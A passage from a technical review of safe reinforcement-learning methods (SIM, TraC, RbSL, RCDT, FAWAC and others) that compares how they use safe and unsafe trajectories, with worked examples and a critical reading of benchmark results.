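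Both results also assume that some policy can avoid the deleted trajectories completely while keeping the others in the same proportions. Hoang and colleagues note that the environment may make this impossible. For example, the hurried driver in the previous section meets heavy traffic in half of the episodes and can't choose to have only the traffic-free ones. The proofs also concern whole trajectories and an exact optimum, whereas the working algorithm compares individual state-action pairs and learns by gradient steps.

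An example from Hoang and colleagues shows why the procedure needs the good set. A policy chooses among trajectories with return and cost (R, C) of (2, 5), (3, 1) and (8, 1), with probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5. The cost limit is 2, so the first trajectory is bad. The policy's average return is 5.8, although they print 5.6. A learner trained only to avoid (2, 5) could do so by choosing (3, 1) with probability 4/5 and (8, 1) with probability 1/5, which lowers the average return to 4.

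### Results in SafetyGym

Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on six SafetyGym tasks, in which a simple point robot or a car had to reach goals, press buttons or push a block past hazards. They used six random seeds and a cost limit of 18. The starting policies came from PPO-Lagrangian, a version of the Lagrangian method. They compared SIM with PPO-Lagrangian, three other constrained algorithms and an unconstrained one.

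In the reported experiments, SIM earned the highest reward of the safe methods on all six tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian generally came second. The unconstrained algorithm usually earned more but far exceeded the limit. On the two pushing tasks, SIM matched or beat the unconstrained algorithm, so staying safe did not have to reduce reward there.

SIM may have had an advantage in training time because it starts from a policy that has already been trained. In a separate experiment on two car tasks, Hoang and colleagues varied this earlier training from 10 million to 30 million steps, and the plotted training runs lasted another 30 million. A fair comparison would give the other methods the same total. SIM earned less when it began from the weaker policies but still outperformed PPO-Lagrangian, so it doesn't need a fully trained starting policy, although even the weakest one had already trained for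 10 million steps.

Another experiment, run on two tasks, removed either the good set or the bad set from the classifier's training. Both versions did worse than the full method. This fits the theoretical point that avoiding bad trajectories isn't enough to find good ones, and suggests the bad set adds information too.

On the two goal tasks, a policy cloned directly from the good set earned more reward than SIM but exceeded the cost limit, even though every trajectory it copied was within the limit. A cloning loss that also pushed the policy away from bad trajectories gave either low reward or high cost. The labels alone therefore don't explain SIM's results. SIM keeps acting in the environment, so when a small error leads to a high-cost episode, that episode enters the bad set and later training can correct the error.

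Hoang and colleagues ran SIM from six random starting policies on the task where the point robot pushes a block, and one run never reached a high reward because R_G was fixed. They repeated that run with a moving threshold, set in each round to the current batch's mean return plus two standard deviations. If returns follow a bell curve, about 2% of trajectories exceed this value, however weak the policy is. The repeated run improved and outperformed the PPO baseline. But where the policy could already reach the fixed threshold, the moving threshold performed worse than the fixed one.

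That experiment repaired only one run, so it is limited evidence for the rule. The rule may also select for luck, because in a task with random layouts, many of the episodes in the top 2% of returns will have had easy starts. A fixed R_G near the starting policy's mean accepts more ordinary successes, which may be one reason it worked better when the policy could reach that threshold.

SIM's cost threshold can move too. In one variant, Hoang and colleagues replaced the limit on average cost with a limit on conditional value at risk, the average cost of the worst episodes (here, the worst half). A trajectory then counted as good only if its cost plus about 0.8 standard deviations of the batch's costs was at most the limit, κ. The threshold for a trajectory's cost therefore rises as the policy's costs become more consistent. With a limit of 18, it is about 10 when the standard deviation is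 10 and about 14 when the standard deviation is 5. They report that this variant earned more reward than the other methods at the same expected cost as the best of them.

### Starting with a loose limit

The looser limit of 28 gave SIM rewarding trajectories to imitate. An agent trained at 18 from the beginning may never learn how to earn a high return. A policy with an average cost of 28 exceeds the stricter limit on average, but its cost varies from episode to episode. If its costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12, about a fifth of its trajectories cost 18 or less, and SIM can select the rewarding ones among them. With a final limit of 5, fewer than 3% would qualify. The starting limit therefore has to be close enough to the final one that the policy already produces enough trajectories within the final limit.

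SIM changes the threshold in one jump. *Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) lowers it linearly to its final value over a set number of training epochs. The method multiplies each reward by a weight that depends on the episode's expected total cost. In the paper's illustration with a threshold of 25, the weight is near 1 for most costs below the threshold, about 0.67 at a cost of 24, 0 at 25 and −2 at 26. If the final threshold applied from the start, a new policy that was well over it would have many of its rewards turned into large penalties. The looser early threshold delays these penalties until the policy has had time to improve.

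A fixed schedule can tighten the limit too early or too late. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) first trains a controller with no limit on its states, then sets the next stage's limit according to how well the first policy respected the constraint. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025) apply the limit to every episode instead of the average, and an episode that exceeds it earns no reward. Under a strict final limit, a new agent may almost never earn a reward and so have little to learn from, so they adjust the limit continually.

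One rule chooses the smallest cost budget, never below the final limit, at which the current policy still reaches a chosen average reward, β. If the policy can't reach β even without a budget, the rule lowers β to the average the policy can reach. The algorithm runs the policy several times, records each return and cost, and finds the budget by binary search. It doesn't need new trials for each candidate budget, because the recorded costs already show which episodes would stay within it.

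Suppose the policy produces the five trajectories of the earlier example equally often, the final limit is 20 and β is 3. With a budget of 20, only the last three trajectories count, and the average reward is (6 + 4 + 2)/5 = 2.4, which is below β. The rule therefore sets the budget to 35, so (8, 35) also counts and the average is 4. If training later leads the policy to produce only (8, 35) and (6, 18), equally often, the average reward at a budget of 20 is 3, which meets β. The rule then sets the budget to the final limit, and (8, 35) stops earning reward.

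Tzannetos and colleagues proved that, in a simple tree-shaped environment, this rule speeds up learning compared with applying the final limit from the start. They also tested it in a navigation task and on a language model solving arithmetic problems, where the limit applied to the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the model's written reasoning. In one example, the reasoning eventually shrank to a single short calculation while the answer stayed correct. Long answers do no damage during training, so the language-model experiment supports the schedule for a resource limit but doesn't show whether it is safe for tasks where mistakes could cause collisions.

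*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) proposes the opposite schedule for this reason. It starts with a small safety budget and raises it to the target, on the hypothesis that a policy can quickly learn which actions are extremely unsafe when the budget is small. The aim is to reduce violations during training, which a loose start permits or even encourages. In a simulator, early violations waste only computing time, and a loose start can provide the successful episodes that later training needs. For a robot learning among people, early violations could injure someone, so a strict start may be better even if the robot discovers rewarding behaviour more slowly.

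## Should unsafe experience be thrown away or used as a warning?

The violations in an offline dataset have already happened, so a policy can learn from them without causing new ones. BC-Safe discards every trajectory that exceeds the cost limit. SIM, the online method from the previous section, trains the policy to avoid such trajectories. A designer can also search unsafe trajectories for moments when the agent got out of danger and train a policy to do the same.

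Suppose a car drifts towards a neighbour, spends 25 steps too close when the limit is 20, and then steers back into its lane. If the designer discards this drive, the cloned policy won't learn either the drift or the correction from it. Training the policy away from the whole drive makes the drift less likely, but may also make the correction less likely. Recovery learning keeps the correction, as long as the method can separate it from the drift.

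### Labelling a fixed dataset

Gong and colleagues apply the idea of good and bad sets to offline learning. Their method, TraC (short for trajectory classification), first splits the data at the cost limit κ, then ranks the safe trajectories by return:

- Desirable: C ≤ κ, with a return in the top x% of the safe trajectories
- Undesirable: C > κ, or C ≤ κ with a return in the bottom y% of the safe trajectories

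Any safe trajectory between the two percentiles gets no label.

SIM's threshold R_G is a return that suits one task and one starting policy. A percentile cutoff, such as the top half by return, works on any set of safe trajectories without choosing such a number. But if all the safe trajectories have low returns, so does the top half. Where return and cost rise together, the top half also lies close to the cost limit.

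In the five-trajectory example, with a cost limit of 20 and x and y both set to a third, only the trajectory with (reward, cost) of (6, 18) is desirable. The undesirable set contains (10, 60), (8, 35) and (2, 0), and (4, 8) has no label. A policy cloned from the desirable set would again have a cost of 18, so TraC relies on the undesirable set to keep copying errors from pushing the policy over the limit.

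Each labelled trajectory also has a weight, w. With R_min and R_max as the lowest and highest returns in the whole dataset, and u = (R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min), the weights are:

- Desirable: w = δ + (1 − δ)u
- Undesirable but safe: w = δ + (1 − δ)(1 − u)
- Unsafe: w = 1

The constant δ is the smallest possible weight. The paper's main text sets it to 0.5, but its list of experimental settings gives 0.7. With 0.7, the (6, 18) trajectories have a weight of 0.85 and the (2, 0) trajectories have a weight of 1. Every unsafe trajectory counts equally, whether its cost is 21 or 200.

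### Turning the labels into a loss

The simplest way to use these labels would be to extend behaviour cloning by raising log π(a|s) for actions in desirable trajectories and lowering it for actions in undesirable ones. Gong and colleagues reject this because a log-probability has no lower bound, so making a bad action less likely always improves the objective, however unlikely the action already is.

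Their own policies illustrate the problem. The network outputs a single action, and they compute the log-probability of a recorded action as minus the squared distance between the two. Moving the output from 1 unit away from a bad action to 2 units away improves the objective by 3, and moving it from 2 to 3 improves it by 5, so the push gets stronger as the output moves further away. In any state where the bad examples outweigh the good ones, nothing stops the output from moving far outside the data.

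TraC instead gives each trajectory a score that compares the new policy π with a reference policy π_ref, a behaviour clone of the entire dataset:

ψ(τ) = Σ γᵗ α ln[π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t)], summed over the steps t

Here γ discounts later steps and α sets the scale. The score is 0 if the new policy behaves exactly like the reference, and positive if it makes the recorded actions more likely overall. The sigmoid, σ(ψ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ψ)), converts the score into a probability that the trajectory is desirable. Small changes at every step are enough to classify a long trajectory with confidence. For example, with α = 0.2 and no discounting, making each action in a 200-step trajectory 5% more likely gives a score of about 1.95 and a probability of 0.88.

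The loss is the usual one for a two-class classifier, with y = 1 for desirable trajectories and y = 0 for undesirable ones:

L = −E[λ_d w y ln σ(ψ) + λ_u w (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(ψ))]

The constants λ_d and λ_u balance the two sets. SIM trains a separate classifier and then runs reinforcement learning on its output. In TraC, this loss trains only the policy, which learns to act by learning to classify trajectories.

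This loss removes the instability because the push away from a bad trajectory shrinks toward zero as the policy makes that trajectory less likely. The push is proportional to σ(ψ), which is 0.5 when the score ψ is 0, about 0.12 at −2 and less than 0.01 at −5.

The score also covers the whole trajectory, so the policy can lower it by changing only a few actions. If an action is equally common in both sets, training pushes its probability both up and down. The policy should therefore mostly keep the ordinary lane-keeping found in unsafe drives, but lose the drift that appears only in those drives.

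Gong and colleagues take the form of the score from work on human preferences. If a policy is optimal under a penalty for departing from π_ref, α ln(π/π_ref) equals an action's advantage, or how the action compares with the policy's usual behaviour in that state. The sum of the advantages along a trajectory measures how close it comes to optimal behaviour. A trajectory with a high score can still be rare. Suppose the reference produces one trajectory with probability 0.2 and another with probability 0.001, and the policy doubles both. Without discounting, the two trajectories get the same score, although their probabilities are now 0.4 and 0.002.

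TraC often trains on segments instead of whole trajectories, using three-quarters of an episode in SafetyGymnasium and a quarter in MetaDrive. If each segment takes the label of its trajectory, the labels become less reliable, because a quarter of an unsafe drive may contain no violation. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) labels each segment by its own cost and scales the limit to the segment's length, so a limit of 20 for 1,000 steps becomes 5 for a 250-step segment. But when costs come in bursts, this rule can label part of a safe episode as unsafe. A 250-step segment with a cost of 8 exceeds its limit even if the rest of the episode has no cost.

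### Results on the 38 tasks

Gong and colleagues tested TraC on all of DSRL. The last two columns are counts from their task-by-task results.

| Simulator | x / y | TraC reward / cost | BC-Safe reward / cost | Tasks over the limit, TraC | Tasks over the limit, BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium | 50 / 50 | 0.40 / 0.92 | 0.34 / 0.75 | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 |
| BulletSafetyGym | 50 / 0 | 0.61 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
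| MetaDrive | 25 / 0 | 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.18 / 0.58 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

The largest gain is in MetaDrive, where TraC earns almost three times BC-Safe's reward at about the same average cost. On the hard road with sparse traffic, TraC has a cost of 0.64 and a reward of 0.43, compared with BC-Safe's unexplained cost of 3.25 and reward of 0.17.

TraC's results are less convincing in SafetyGymnasium. It exceeds the limit on four tasks, as BC-Safe does, and by a wider margin on most of them. Its highest cost is 3.21 on SwimmerVelocity, where BC-Safe's is 1.07. The other three are HalfCheetahVelocity (2.50), CarCircle2 (2.33) and CarCircle1 (1.85). The remaining 17 tasks average about 0.53, so the simulator's average of 0.92 combines many results well under the limit with a few large violations.

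On HalfCheetahVelocity, BC-Safe stayed well within the cost limit, at 0.54. TraC raised the reward from 0.88 to 0.96 but exceeded the limit. This may be because TraC prefers the safe trajectories with the highest returns. In a task that rewards speed, those trajectories probably run just below the speed limit, so a policy that imitates them but runs slightly too fast incurs a cost at almost every step. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the four-legged Ant has the same kind of task and its cost stays at 0.15.

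*DexDICE* independently reran TraC with the true rewards and costs on its re-curated version of the benchmark, and TraC met the limit on 30 of the 38 tasks. Its average rewards in SafetyGymnasium (0.38) and BulletSafetyGym (0.62) were close to the original results. TraC again exceeded the limit on HalfCheetahVelocity, with a cost of 2.93, and on both CarCircle tasks. Its cost on SwimmerVelocity was only 0.01, so its failure there in the original test may not be a lasting weakness of the method.

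In the MetaDrive rerun, TraC had an average reward of only 0.34 and an average cost of 0.04. *DexDICE* attributes the low returns of TraC and similar methods to a bias towards conservative behaviour. But the Constrained Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from target values for reward and cost, also had an average cost of about 0.04 in the rerun, compared with 0.80 in its original MetaDrive results. Much of the change probably comes from the different data and test conditions.

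TraC also needs accurate labels. In another test, *DexDICE* replaced the true rewards and costs with predictions from two classifiers per task. One learned to distinguish ten trajectories marked as safe from the full, unlabelled dataset, and the other learned to distinguish ten marked as high-return from the same dataset. TraC still met the limit on 29 tasks, but its average reward fell to 0.19 in SafetyGymnasium and 0.35 in BulletSafetyGym.

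### How much do the warnings contribute?

Unlike BC-Safe, TraC favours the safe trajectories with the highest returns and trains away from unsafe ones. The main results don't separate the effects of these two differences. Gong and colleagues also compared the full method, on three tasks, with versions that used only the desirable or only the undesirable trajectories. Undesirable trajectories alone gave very low rewards and sometimes very high costs. Desirable trajectories alone gave high rewards and relatively low costs, and using both sets gave the best results.

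Much of TraC's gain in reward may therefore come from choosing better safe trajectories, and less of it from using the unsafe ones. A policy cloned from the top quarter of safe drives would be a useful comparison in MetaDrive, where the gain was largest.

Unsafe examples alone are weak guides because they rule out only the mistakes they contain. This matters most when nobody has recorded the costs. *SafeMIL* (2025) and *OSIL* (2026) address that case, in which the designer has a few trajectories labeled unacceptable and many unlabeled ones. SafeDICE, an earlier method for the same case, estimates how often a low-cost policy would visit each state and take each action, then trains the policy to match those frequencies. In *DexDICE*'s tests, SafeDICE exceeded the limit on 20 of the 38 tasks. *DexDICE* attributes this to the unsafe examples covering too little of the unsafe region, which left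 gaps for the policy to exploit.

TraC guards against such gaps by pretraining a clone of the full dataset, which serves as both the starting point and the reference. Without that pretraining, the average reward in BulletSafetyGym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and the average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. In AntCircle, the robot earned no reward and incurred no cost, while in BallCircle it earned almost no reward at a cost of 6.68.

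Gong and colleagues also replaced the reference in the score with a uniform distribution, which treats all actions as equally likely. The average reward stayed at 0.61, but the average cost rose to 0.99. They see this as evidence that the reference keeps the policy from drifting away from the data. But nearly all of the increase comes from AntCircle, where the cost rose from 0.98 to 4.73. The other seven tasks had an average cost of 0.45 with either reference. If the policies in this test still started from the clone, the starting point matters more on most tasks than the comparison in the score.

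### Were x and y tuned in the simulator?

In BulletSafetyGym and MetaDrive, y was 0, so no safe trajectory counted as undesirable. Safe trajectories with low returns counted as undesirable only in SafetyGymnasium.

Gong and colleagues varied x and y on two tasks. In AntCircle, the reward hardly changed, while the cost fell as x increased and was lowest with y at 0. On a medium-difficulty driving task, raising either percentage lowered both reward and cost. The effect of x makes sense because a larger x admits safe trajectories with lower returns, which often have lower costs too.

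They also varied the balance between desirable and undesirable trajectories, using the rule λ_d N_d = η λ_u N_u, where N_d and N_u are the numbers of each. Raising η from 0.25 to 2 lowered the reward from 0.74 to 0.66 on the driving task and from 0.21 to 0.14 on a task where a car pushes a block. They explain that a higher η puts less weight on desirable trajectories, but under their formula it puts more. Either the formula or the explanation must be reversed, so a designer should test which way η shifts the balance before relying on it.

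They conclude that TraC is robust to these choices. The rewards support this conclusion better than the costs do. On AntCircle, the cost is 0.98 at the chosen settings and 1.18 at one other value of η, while the reward differs by only 0.01. The policy is so close to the cost limit that a small change in settings can make it unsafe.

All of these scores come from running the finished policies in the simulator. The paper says it shows how to set x and y empirically, but it describes no way to choose them from the recorded data alone. For a real car, this would mean test-driving several policies to find the unsafe ones, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. TraC's published scores may therefore be better than a designer should expect on a new task.

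*DexDICE* gives an idea of how much such tuning can help. Its method has a setting that controls how many of the safe examples a classifier may reject. With one fixed value for every task, the method met the limit on 31 of 38 tasks. Choosing the best value for each task after seeing the test results raised the number to 36. TraC used only one pair of percentages per simulator, which leaves much less room for this kind of selection, so tuning probably helped it less.

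### Learning recovery from costly successes

In *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Tasks with Recovery Policy*, Cao, Yan and colleagues (2024) keep trajectories that BC-Safe might delete. In their simulated tasks, a robot arm has to reach a goal position, or lift, push or slide an object there, without hitting an obstacle. The reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Each step inside a box around the obstacle adds a cost of 1, and the limit on average cost is 1.5.

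Their method, RbSL, trains two policies. The goal policy learns from all the data and heads for the goal. The recovery policy takes over when the goal policy's next action looks too dangerous, according to a learned estimate:

Q_C(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q_C(s′, a′)]

Here c is the cost of the current step, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first violation, so Q_C is roughly the probability of entering the box, discounted more the later the entry happens, and it can't exceed 1. Cao and colleagues use the same symbol for the switching threshold and the cost limit, but the arm would never switch at a threshold of 1.5, so the threshold they used must be lower.

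The data for the recovery policy pass through two filters:

1. Remove trajectories with a return of 0, which never reached the goal.
2. Remove trajectories with a cost of 0, which never entered the box.

The remaining trajectories got into danger and still succeeded. In the five-trajectory example, this selection would keep (10, 60), (8, 35), (6, 18) and (4, 8) and drop (2, 0), the safest. Cao and colleagues argue that random trajectories make safe actions hard to learn, and that some zero-cost trajectories are useless for learning recovery because the arm never had to get out of danger.

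They also change the costs so that the recovery policy can tell leaving the box from entering it. If a step costs 1 and the next costs 0, they set the first cost to 0. A record of 0, 1, 1, 1, 0 becomes 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, so training no longer penalizes the action that takes the arm out of the box.

The recovery policy maximizes Q_r − λ(Q_C − threshold), where Q_r estimates the future task reward and λ is a large penalty, so it learns to get around the obstacle and still reach the goal rather than simply retreat. The paper prints this objective as a minimum, which would favour dangerous actions that fail the task. Training also pushes Q_r towards 0 for actions that don't appear in the data, to stop the policy from choosing actions whose value it overestimates.

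Cao and colleagues made 14 datasets by mixing trajectories from a trained expert with random ones in different proportions. On average, RbSL succeeded in 73% of episodes, with a cost of 1.22. The four other methods averaged success rates between 42% and 65% and costs between 2.0 and 6.4. Avoiding the obstacle also helped in reaching the goal here, because a collision often ruins the task.

RbSL still exceeded the limit on five datasets. At least 80% of the data in each was random, so there were few expert trajectories to learn from. In the sliding task, a competing method called GoFAR reached the goal more often than RbSL but had more collisions.

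In a second simulation, RbSL had a success rate of 96.7% and a cost of 0.98, compared with 78.3% and 1.49 for WGCSL, the method on which its goal policy is based. The researchers then moved the trained policy to a physical arm without further tuning and showed it pushing an object around an obstacle, but they give no success rate for this test.

These experiments support the two-policy design more than the filter, because none of them tests a recovery policy trained on unfiltered data. The tasks also suit recovery learning unusually well. A violation means coming too close to an obstacle, and the episode continues afterward, so the data can show how to return to safety. If a car's recorded violations are crashes that end the drive, those drives contain no recovery to copy, and the designer can only discard them or train the policy to avoid the behavior in them.

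## Do gradual weights work better than a cut-off, and should they apply to episodes or single steps?

A cost cut-off of 20 keeps a trajectory with a cost of 19 and deletes one with a cost of 21, even though the driving in both may be almost identical. TraC treats the two even more differently, because it can train the policy to repeat the first and avoid the second.

Gradual weighting keeps every trajectory and gives it a weight that falls smoothly as its cost rises. In weighted cloning, a trajectory with a weight of 2 counts as if it occurred twice in the data. A cut-off is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

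### Weighting whole trajectories

RCDT, the method in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives each trajectory the weight

W(τ) = exp(αR) × σ(γ(C₀ − C))

The first factor grows with the return R, and α sets how fast. The second uses the sigmoid σ from the previous section and falls from 1 to 0 as the cost C passes a reference cost C₀. With C₀ = 20 and γ = 0.2, this factor is 0.97 at a cost of 2, 0.55 at 19 and 0.45 at 21. A larger γ makes the fall steeper, and a very large one makes it almost a cut-off.

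The table applies the formula to the five equally common trajectories used earlier, with α = 0.5.

| (R, C) | Return factor | Cost factor | Weight | Share of training | Share under BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 60) | 148.4 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.2% | 0% |
| (8, 35) | 54.6 | 0.047 | 2.6 | 11% | 0% |
| (6, 18) | 20.1 | 0.60 | 12.0 | 50% | 33% |
| (4, 8) | 7.4 | 0.92 | 6.8 | 28% | 33% |
| (2, 0) | 2.7 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 11% | 33% |

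A perfect clone of the weighted data would have an average return of 5.2 and an average cost of 15.1. BC-Safe had a return of 4 and a cost of 8.7, and the looser filter that kept every cost up to 35 had a return of 5 and a cost of 15.3. The weighted policy does slightly better than the looser filter. Its return is higher because it copies the low-return (2, 0) trajectories less often, and its cost is lower because it copies the high-cost (8, 35) trajectories less often.

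Gradual weights can still produce an unsafe average. Raising α to 1 brings the average cost to 22.7, which is over the limit. Well above C₀, the logarithm of the weight is close to αR − γ(C − C₀), so one extra unit of return offsets α/γ extra units of cost. This is another form of the fixed penalty from the first section, and its size is just as hard to choose. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* doesn't report the values of α and γ used for its results. The right α also depends on the scale of the returns, which run to about 20 in some of the navigation tasks and almost 3,000 in some of the velocity tasks.

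Some methods fall between a cut-off and a smooth weight. RDT, an earlier method for ordinary offline learning, pulls the policy towards an expert policy cloned from the near-best trajectories. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, if the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width, this pull is equivalent to giving the near-best trajectories a weight of 1 + α and all others a weight of 1. The weight still changes abruptly between the two groups, but the policy learns from both.

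### What the weight contributes

RCDT builds on the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) from the previous section. Besides the trajectory weight, it adds a term that favours actions with a high estimated future reward, and a penalty on estimated future cost that grows when the policy's cost is too high. The ablation removed these parts one at a time on three velocity tasks. Each cell shows normalized reward and cost.

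| Version | Swimmer | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, with none of the three | 0.63 / 0.30 | 0.61 / 0.22 | 0.79 / 0.03 |
| RCDT without trajectory weights | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.04 |
| RCDT without reward estimates | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.01 |
| RCDT without the cost penalty | 0.68 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.54 | 0.80 / 0.08 |
| Full RCDT | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.45 | 0.80 / 0.01 |

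Adding the weights to the other two parts mostly lowers cost, although the paper describes them mainly as a way to raise reward. Reward rises by only 0.01 on each task, while cost falls from 0.76 to 0.46 on Swimmer and from 0.78 to 0.45 on Hopper. Every version was within the cost limit, so the ablation doesn't show that the weights can make an unsafe policy safe.

It also doesn't compare gradual weights with a cut-off. That would require training the same model twice, once with gradual weights and once on only the trajectories within the limit. The results include BC-Safe, but it uses a simpler network that doesn't take target values for reward and cost, so any difference could come from the network or from the cut-off.

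On 34 tasks from the wider benchmark, which exclude the four Button tasks, RCDT exceeded the cost limit on 5, CDT on 11 and BC-Safe on 6. RCDT also earned much more reward than BC-Safe. However, on nine of the tasks counted as safe, RCDT's cost is between 0.95 and 0.99 of the limit, so small changes in the data or settings could push it over. The researchers also tuned the strength of the reward term separately for each environment.

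*Certified Safety Curation* comes closer to a direct test, though for return instead of cost. It started from sets of trajectories that had passed a safety filter, and most of these sets had a statistical guarantee that held. It then favoured higher returns with either a hard rule or a gradual one. The hard rule kept the top half of trajectories by return. The gradual rule drew each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(z), where z is how many standard deviations its return is above the average (negative if below), capped at 1, 2 or 3 in either direction.

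Across 13 datasets, the hard cut-off produced one unsafe policy in 13 settings, and gradual weights produced one in 39. The cut-off failed on a task where a simulated car runs along a corridor. Gradual weights failed only at their strongest setting, on a dataset in which 34% of the trajectories were unsafe, and the cut-off stayed within the limit on that dataset. On one dataset for the HalfCheetah robot, a gradual weight capped at 2 raised the return from 2,104 to 2,271 with almost no loss of safety. These results slightly favour gradual weights, but one failure each is too few to settle the question. They also suggest that the share of unsafe trajectories in the data matters at least as much as the shape of the weight.

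### Weighting single steps

A trajectory weight applies equally to every action in an episode. If a driver handles nine bends well and cuts the tenth, all ten get the same weight. Weighting single steps could let the learner copy the nine good bends and ignore the last.

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, do this with advantages. The advantage A(s, a) of an action is the expected future reward after taking it, minus the policy's average future reward from the same state. The cost advantage A_C(s, a) is the same difference for cost, so a positive value means that the action is more dangerous than average. FAWAC clones each recorded action with the weight

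w(s, a) = exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a)) / β]

where ν sets how heavily cost counts and β is called the temperature. The formula comes from asking which policy has the highest expected advantage while it meets the cost limit and stays close to the behaviour policy. The answer is to multiply the behaviour policy's probability for each action by this weight and rescale, and weighted cloning approximates the result.

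Suppose a car approaches a bend, and the recorded drivers brake half the time and hold their speed the other half. Braking has an advantage of −1 and a cost advantage of −0.2, while holding speed has an advantage of +1 and a cost advantage of +0.2. With ν = 20 and β = 2, the values in the paper's experiments, braking has a weight of e^1.5, or about 4.5, and holding speed has a weight of 0.22. The clone therefore brakes about 95% of the time. Without the cost term, the weights would be 0.61 and 1.65, and the clone would brake 27% of the time.

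The temperature β controls how far the policy moves from the recorded behaviour. When β is very high, all weights are close to 1 and training amounts to ordinary behaviour cloning. When β is very low, the policy almost always takes the recorded action with the best combined score, which makes it more sensitive to errors in the advantage estimates. Koirala and colleagues found that lowering either β or ν tended to raise reward slightly but could also raise cost.

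FAWAC has two main versions. FAWAC-M learns a separate ν for each state, raising it where the expected future cost is over the limit. FAWAC-P uses a fixed ν and applies it only in states where the expected future cost has reached the limit. The simpler FAWAC-P did better in the experiments.

### Why the tempting variant ignores reward

A third version, FAWAC-T, is meant for tempting data. Its weight is only exp(−A_C / β).

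One reason for dropping the reward term is that the original derivation assumes the agent can stay within the limit from every recorded state. In tempting data, many states come from episodes that are already going wrong, and a policy held close to the recorded behaviour may be unable to stay within the limit from there. Koirala and colleagues treat such states as infeasible and aim only to reduce cost in them.

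The other reason is that the behaviour policy already earns more reward than the best safe policy, so a clone of it starts with more than it can safely keep. A reward term would push the clone further towards violations. On conservative data, leaving out the reward term would be a mistake, because nothing would push an overly cautious clone to earn more.

Without a reward term or ν, the temperature β alone sets the balance between reward and safety. In the bend example, braking gets 1.2 times the weight of holding speed at β = 2, and 55 times the weight at β = 0.1. A high temperature therefore keeps risky actions such as holding speed, while a low one selects the recorded actions with the lowest cost.

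### FAWAC's results

Koirala and colleagues tested the method on BulletSafetyGym's six ball, car and drone tasks. FAWAC-P had an average reward of 0.59 and an average cost of 0.17, compared with 0.66 and 3.17 for a policy cloned from all the data. On CarCircle, FAWAC-P had both a higher reward than the clone (0.68 against 0.58) and a lower cost (0.12 against 3.74). A policy can improve on both measures by combining good steps from different trajectories.

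To create the tempting data, the researchers deleted 90% of the trajectories with a cost of 30 or less. They set the cost limit at 20. FAWAC-T averaged a reward of 0.56 and a cost of 0.46, compared with 0.71 and 2.71 for plain behavior cloning. All three versions had an average cost within the limit on all six tasks.

Koirala and colleagues didn't include BC-Safe. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists benchmark results in which BC-Safe averages a reward of 0.51 and a cost of 0.75 over the same six tasks. FAWAC-P looks better on both, although the runs come from different studies. The averages may also hide some violations. Koirala and colleagues' scores cover test limits of 10, 20 and 40, but they report only one training limit, which is on discounted cost. If the policy behaves the same way at all three test limits, FAWAC-P's cost score of 0.78 on BallCircle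 means a raw cost of about 13, which exceeds the limit of 10.

### The argument for whole trajectories

*Certified Safety Curation* argues that reweighting single steps breaks up safe behaviour. Avoiding an obstacle may take a long series of actions that only work together, such as slowing early, turning wide and straightening late. A step weight can make each action more likely without making the whole series likely. Selecting complete safe trajectories keeps the series intact.

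Its Proposition 4 proves this for a simple corridor. At each of T steps, the agent takes either a safe action, which costs 0, or a risky one, which costs 1. The state contains only the step number, and the cost limit is 0. A fraction q of the recorded trajectories come from an expert who always takes the safe action. In the others, the agent takes the safe action with probability p at each step, independently of its earlier actions.

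A clone sees only the step number, so it can't tell whether it has followed the expert up to that point. It learns how often the safe action occurs in the data as a whole, which is p̄ = q + (1 − q)p. If step weights make every safe action count W times as much as a risky one, the clone takes the safe action with probability

p′ = p̄W / (p̄W + 1 − p̄)

and gets through the corridor without a violation with probability (p′)^T.

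In the paper's simulation, q is 0.2 and p is 0.7, so p̄ is 0.76. With W = 20, the clone takes the safe action 98.4% of the time, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is less than one in a million. With W = 400, the chance is about 45%. A 95% chance requires a W of about 6,200, or about 620 if the corridor has only 100 steps. The required weight grows in proportion to episode length, so any fixed cap on the weights fails once episodes are long enough.

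Selecting the zero-cost trajectories solves the problem, because every action in them is safe. The data need only one such trajectory. With 20 trajectories and q = 0.2, the probability of having at least one is about 99%.

Weights based only on state safety have no effect in this corridor, because both actions lead to the same next state. But deleting the risky steps would work as well as selecting trajectories, since it makes W infinite. The proof therefore rules out capped weights, but not every method that works on single steps.

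### The test with exact values

Step weights might fail only because the learner's estimates are poor. To check this, *Certified Safety Curation* replaced its learned safety values with exact ones on nine SafetyGymnasium tasks (five velocity and four Goal). The learned values come from comparisons of short clips and depend on the state but not the action. The counts below come from the paper's task-by-task results.

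| Training method | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|
| Clone of all data, no weights | 2 of 9 |
| Step weights from learned safety values | 7 of 9 |
| Step weights from the true cost of each step | 2 of 9 |
| Step weights from the true discounted future cost | 1 of 9 |
| Step weights from a model of future cost that compares actions | 5 of 9 |
| Clone of the truly safe trajectories (BC-Safe) | 8 of 9 |

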